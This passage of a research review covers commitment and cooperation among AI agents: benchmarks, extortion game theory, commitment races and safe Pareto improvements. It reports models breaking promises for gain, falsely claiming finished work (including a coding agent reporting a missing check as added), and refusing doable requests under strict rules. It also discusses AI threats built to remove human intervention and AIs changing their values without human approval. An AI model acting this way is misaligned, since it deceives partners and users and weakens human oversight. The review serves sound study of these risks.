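| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
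| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a device, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in Public Goods.

Contracts and mediators did best on average, but their lead over repetition came from two games. Repetition did nearly as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and better than either in the Trust Game.

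Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. Payoffs were lower when agents knew about their partner's earlier partners, although in theory this should help them by letting them tell punishment from betrayal. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, although the incentives to cooperate are weaker then. It seems that reputation failed here because the models handled long records badly, rather than because agents are easy to rename.

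Weaker models account for much of the remaining shortfall. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating was the better choice. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned more, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no device.

The experimenters' software carried out every mediator's rule and every contract at no cost. The results therefore show that language models can design and use credible commitments when somebody else guarantees them, but not whether anyone could provide that guarantee in practice.

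### Broken promises in a trading game

Wyse and colleagues built a game, CT-Bench, in which agents could also make promises that nobody enforced. Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the square's color. Both agents have two green chips for the start and goal squares, but one agent's other chips are all red and the other's are all blue. An agent gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

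An agent can promise to pay chips for some of the other's later steps if the other does the same. Each chip an agent keeps is worth 5 points, so an agent whose steps have already been paid for gains by breaking its promise. Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, agents failed to make 32% of their promised payments, averaged across the models. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

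In other games, the agents could negotiate a contract before anyone moved. One type, the code contract, listed the squares for which each agent would provide chips, and a program transferred the chips automatically. An agent that no longer had a chip it owed scored zero for the whole game. With code contracts, the two agents' joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

On 20 of the boards, each agent needed two chips from the other. Both agents reached the goal in 61% of these games without a contract and in 79% with a code contract. The rate was 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and a judge model decided at each step whether it applied.

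The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the code contracts, roughly 1.3 per agent. Each agent needed two, so agents usually had to make further deals during the game. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many deals as those with code contracts. When they turned one down, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code contracts. They seem to have relied too much on a contract that did not cover everything they needed.

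Automatic payment may not explain the whole benefit of code contracts, because negotiating also gave the agents up to eight turns to plan their routes together. Wyse and colleagues tested only binding contracts. Testing the same negotiation without enforcement would show how much the planning contributed. All the models except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each set of rules, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model or board.

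Even a credible promise has to offer the other side something. On the 40 boards where only one agent needed help, code contracts raised the weaker agent's average reward by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. The stronger agent could reach the goal alone, so it had little to gain from a contract that covered only a few of its steps.

### Promises that agents are unable to keep

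Temptation may not explain all the missing payments in CT-Bench, since Wyse and colleagues also counted a payment as missed when the agent had no suitable chip left. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that are impossible to keep from the start. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it may promise to send a reminder tomorrow, although nothing will make it run again by then. These are promises to users, but an agent could make the same mistake with another agent.

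Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for some later action, such as a reminder or a call back. They tested five setups: one with no tools, one with basic tools, and three that added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. Without tools, four open-weight models of modest size failed in 45.9% of responses. They promised something they could not do in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. The automatic checker sometimes flagged harmless answers, but the failure rate was at least 31.5% even after allowing for this. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, though it also judged the answers, including its own.

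A scheduler reduced the smaller models' failure rate to 14.8%. They still sometimes promised a reminder without using the scheduler to set one.

A chatbot without a scheduler cannot send a reminder later, so no penalty can make it keep a promise to send one. A penalty might stop it from making the promise, but only if it has accurate information about what it can do.

Telling the smaller models how their setup worked lowered the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Strict instructions never to promise an action without setting it up removed more failures, but when a scheduler was available, they also made models refuse 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have handled. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better, and increased these refusals by only 0.8 points when a scheduler was available.

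Agents can also break promises they are able to keep and have every reason to keep. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. The two features were compatible, and a pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

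The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 32% of them to commitment failures, which include broken promises and agreements too vague for the partner to verify. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported adding it. Its partner relied on the report, but the check was missing from the combined code.

That agent had nothing to gain by leaving out the check, and a penalty would only have given it one more reason to include it. Khatua and colleagues suggest making such promises easier to verify. An agent could send its partner the exact code it has written, and the pair could test their combined code before either agent reports that it is finished.

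## How the power to commit can cause conflict

A device that holds an agent to a promise can also hold it to a threat, or to a decision that turns out to be a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore calls credible commitment "dual-use", meaning it can do good or harm.

When agents have too little power to commit, useful deals fall through because agents can deceive each other and hide what they are doing. AI systems might also be able to make binding promises that people can't, such as a promise to erase confidential information from memory after using it.

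### Threats and extortion

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives payoffs for a simple case of extortion in which a Threatener demands resources from a Target. The first number in each cell is the Target's payoff.

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
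| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the Target refuses, the Threatener loses 2 points by carrying out the threat and gains nothing. A Threatener that could still choose would back down, so the Target can safely refuse and the threat is pointless. But if the Threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat, the Target gives in, because it loses 5 points by giving in and 10 by refusing.

The Target could bind itself to refuse, which deters the threat if the Threatener finds out in time. If each binds itself before learning what the other has done, the Threatener carries out the threat and both get their worst payoff.

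Extortion can also depend on a credible promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the victim, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the hacker will restore them after payment. The victim should pay at most 30. If software guaranteed that the files would be restored, the hacker could demand almost 100.

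Human institutions don't enforce every commitment. Clifton notes that the law typically doesn't let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. A program that executes whatever rule its owner writes would have no such limit unless somebody built one in.

### Commitments that nobody can stop

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. An enemy might have doubted that the survivors would retaliate once retaliation could no longer save anyone. An automatic launch would remove that doubt. But, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, it would also leave little chance to stop the launch, even if a false alarm had triggered it.

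An AI agent's threat may be credible only if no human can intervene, so an owner has a reason to give up control if they want others to believe the threat. Letting a human intervene weakens the threat and doesn't guarantee control. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

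The risk grows when many agents make commitments that depend on one another, because a few commitments triggered by mistake could then set off many others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends limiting where agents may use such commitments and developing ways to renegotiate them fairly. It also suggests relying more on reputation, supported by unique identifiers for agents. An agent can also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but only if it repeatedly accepts the losses from doing so and escapes punishment.

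### Incompatible demands

Commitments can lead to conflict even when the commitment devices work properly. In its 2026 agenda on preventing such conflicts, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before discovering that the demands add up to 120%.

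Suppose A and B are bargaining over 100 units. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 30 in the fighting, so each gets 50 − 30 = 20 on average. If neither has committed to a demand, they split the units evenly. If only one has committed to demanding 60, the other accepts the remaining 40.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
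| **A binds itself to 60** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

This is a game of Chicken. Let *r* be the probability A assigns to B binding itself. A expects 60(1 − *r*) + 20*r* from binding and 50(1 − *r*) + 40*r* from staying flexible, so binding is better for A whenever *r* is below one third. If each side thinks the other's probability of binding is below one third, both bind themselves and each gets 20.

A could try to avoid this by binding itself to 60 unless B has made an incompatible commitment. But if B knows about the exception, it can bind itself to 60 and be sure that A will back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that each AI may therefore keep its commitment unconditional.

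### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each agent hurries to bind itself first so that the other must give way. Clifton, who takes the term from Daniel Kokotajlo, compares it to two drivers in a game of Chicken who each want to throw out their steering wheel before the other does. The hurry is itself harmful because an agent that commits early has had less time to learn about its rival or to think about what could go wrong.

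Clifton suggests a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent binds itself to fight only if the other refuses a particular split. If both name an even split, each gets 50. The method fails if they have different ideas of a fair split. If A insists on half and B believes 60 is its fair share, they fight, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

Committing first helps an agent only if the other agent gives in. Suppose A considers 50 fair and gives in to a demand for 60 slightly less than three-quarters of the time. B gets 60 when A gives in and 20 when they fight, so B averages just under 60 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 50 and gains nothing by demanding 60 instead of 50. But this policy deters B only if B knows about it before committing, and if B makes the demand anyway, A has to fight slightly more than a quarter of the time.

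Transparency could slow a race to commit or speed it up. Clifton notes that a country that closely monitors its rival is likely to notice the rival building a doomsday device, which makes simultaneous commitments less likely. But in a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an agent that chooses to block information about its rival until it is ready to commit, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. This is risky because the rival may do the same.

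### Safe Pareto improvements

One proposed remedy lets agents keep their demands but makes the clash between them less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for people who let delegates, such as AI systems, bargain for them. These people can make such a change by giving their delegates new instructions, even though they cannot say how likely the delegates are to reach a deal.

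Simulated conflict is the simplest example. A and B agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will simulate the war and honor the result. In the dispute over 100 units, the simulated winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. Each side still demands 60, but a clash now gives it 50 on average instead of 20. The other three cells of the table stay the same.

The two sides have to trust the simulation, but they don't have to agree on a fair split. As with Powell's lottery, they also need a way to bind themselves to the result, because the loser gets nothing by accepting defeat and 20 on average by starting a real war. A penalty worth more than 20 for starting that war would be enough. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards, which is when such a penalty would apply.

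Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. An agent adopts a goal that has no real value to it and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against something it does value. For example, a company's agent might treat the deletion of a worthless file like the loss of the customer database. An extortionist will then threaten the file if that is slightly easier than threatening the database.

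In Clifton's extortion game, a Target that gives in to half of all threats gets an average payoff of −7.5. With a surrogate goal, carrying out a threat destroys nothing of value, so the Target's average rises to −2.5. The Threatener can still extort the Target and averages at least 1.5, so it has no reason to go back to the original threat.

### Why an agent might refuse

An improvement that doesn't itself change agents' demands may still tempt them to start with higher ones. In the table above, the risk of a war that leaves A with only 20 discourages it from binding itself to a demand of 60. If a simulated war replaces the real one, A gets 50 from that outcome instead, and binding itself beats staying flexible by 10 whatever B does. But if A binds itself and war follows, A still gets only 20 if B turns out not to have joined the arrangement, because the war is then real.

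Simulating a war instead of fighting it could leave the weaker side worse off. Suppose A would win a war against B 80% of the time. Because war is destructive, A would normally demand only 60 of the 100 units in dispute, and B would accept the remaining 40. A simulated war destroys nothing, so it is worth 80 to A on average, and A has no reason to settle for less. B is left with 20 and would have done better to refuse the simulation.

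B might therefore join only if A's demand is the same as it would have been if B had refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence. It protects B if A would otherwise raise its demand in response to B's decision. But A might expect B to join, set its demand at 80 in advance and keep it there whatever B decides. The condition is then met, but B has still lost 20 units because of the prospect of a simulated war.

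A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B wouldn't join, which is 60 in this example. The Center has not settled whether this condition is necessary.

### The case for joining anyway

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) identifies conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. The agents submit programs that can read one another's code, as in program equilibrium. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If both programs allow renegotiation, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

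Being willing to renegotiate can't hurt an agent unless others treat it worse for being willing. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain this won't happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues for this assumption on the grounds that if agent A offers a better outcome only to agents that don't respond to its willingness to renegotiate by bargaining harder, then agent B would lose the offer by doing so.

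Agents could also insist on different improvements. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners. The first slot gives the owners payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 and 1. Without a meeting, both owners get 0. If each assistant insists on its owner's favorite slot, the owners don't meet, and renegotiation could fail in the same way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead have each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A shared rule then picks from the outcomes that appear in both sets. The first assistant can offer the third slot as well as the first without rewarding stubbornness, because the other owner gets 1 from either slot. The second assistant can offer the third slot for the same reason, so they can at least agree on that one.

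In general, the proof guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can do better without another doing worse. This is roughly what the agent would get by giving in completely, so the guarantee matters when fighting is worse than surrender. It doesn't help in the dispute over 100 units, where giving in could leave an agent with 0 and a real war is worth 20. The two sides might still agree to simulate the war, but the proof doesn't ensure that they will.

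The result also depends on B being able to check how A's program would have acted if B had refused to renegotiate. Otherwise, A could secretly demand more from agents that accept. Such checks are hard when the agents are neural networks, whose workings other agents can't interpret. Surrogate goals may require less verification, because others might need to check only that the agent's goals have changed.

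The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges other gaps. Agents may judge one another by crude signs, such as whether they use safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The published method for offering sets of outcomes also needs changing, because it offers a fallback even to agents that renegotiate aggressively. The proof also assumes that agents commit independently. This gap matters a good deal because agents in a commitment race try to influence each other by moving first. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but it hasn't checked this precisely.

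### Whether capable AIs would avoid conflict unaided

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) doubts that very capable AIs would find and adopt any solutions that exist to these problems without help. Torges also doubts that aligning each AI with its developers' aims would be enough. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to one during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

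Torges argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily have removed the danger. There are many reasonable ways to divide a good, and no principle of rationality singles out one of them. Two AIs could try to agree on a rule for the division, but each rule favors one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule as well. They would face the same problem in agreeing on how to choose the rule, and so on.

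Separate training could make this problem worse by giving AIs different ideas of an acceptable deal. Torges compares this to cultural differences in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42% to 48% of the money, while those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. This shows that upbringing can affect what people offer, but it is only weak evidence that separately trained AIs would fail to reach deals.

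Torges thinks developers may be better placed to solve the problem than the AIs they build. Developers don't yet know which arrangement would favor them, so they have less to argue about, and they share a strong interest in avoiding disaster. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. But developers in a close race might lock in incompatible choices before seeing what their rivals have done.

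The Center on Long-Term Risk was more optimistic in 2026. It expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, though it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. This would answer part of Torges's argument, because agents can benefit from such improvements without agreeing on a fair split. They still have to agree on an improvement, which is a milder form of the same difficulty. The guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues proved would limit the damage if their assumptions held. Such a guarantee would have been very valuable in the Cuban Missile Crisis, since Torges thinks both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender to nuclear war.

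The Center worries most that early AIs, or the people overseeing them, will make commitments that rule out these improvements later. In April 2026 it reported that the models of the time were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given substantial background material. That evidence is anecdotal, and newer models may do better. But an AI that binds itself to a crude demand before it becomes good at bargaining may be unable to use what it later learns.

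A sensible safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could have the same effect. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because an AI with bad aims could use the exception as a pretext for changing its values, with no human there to check.
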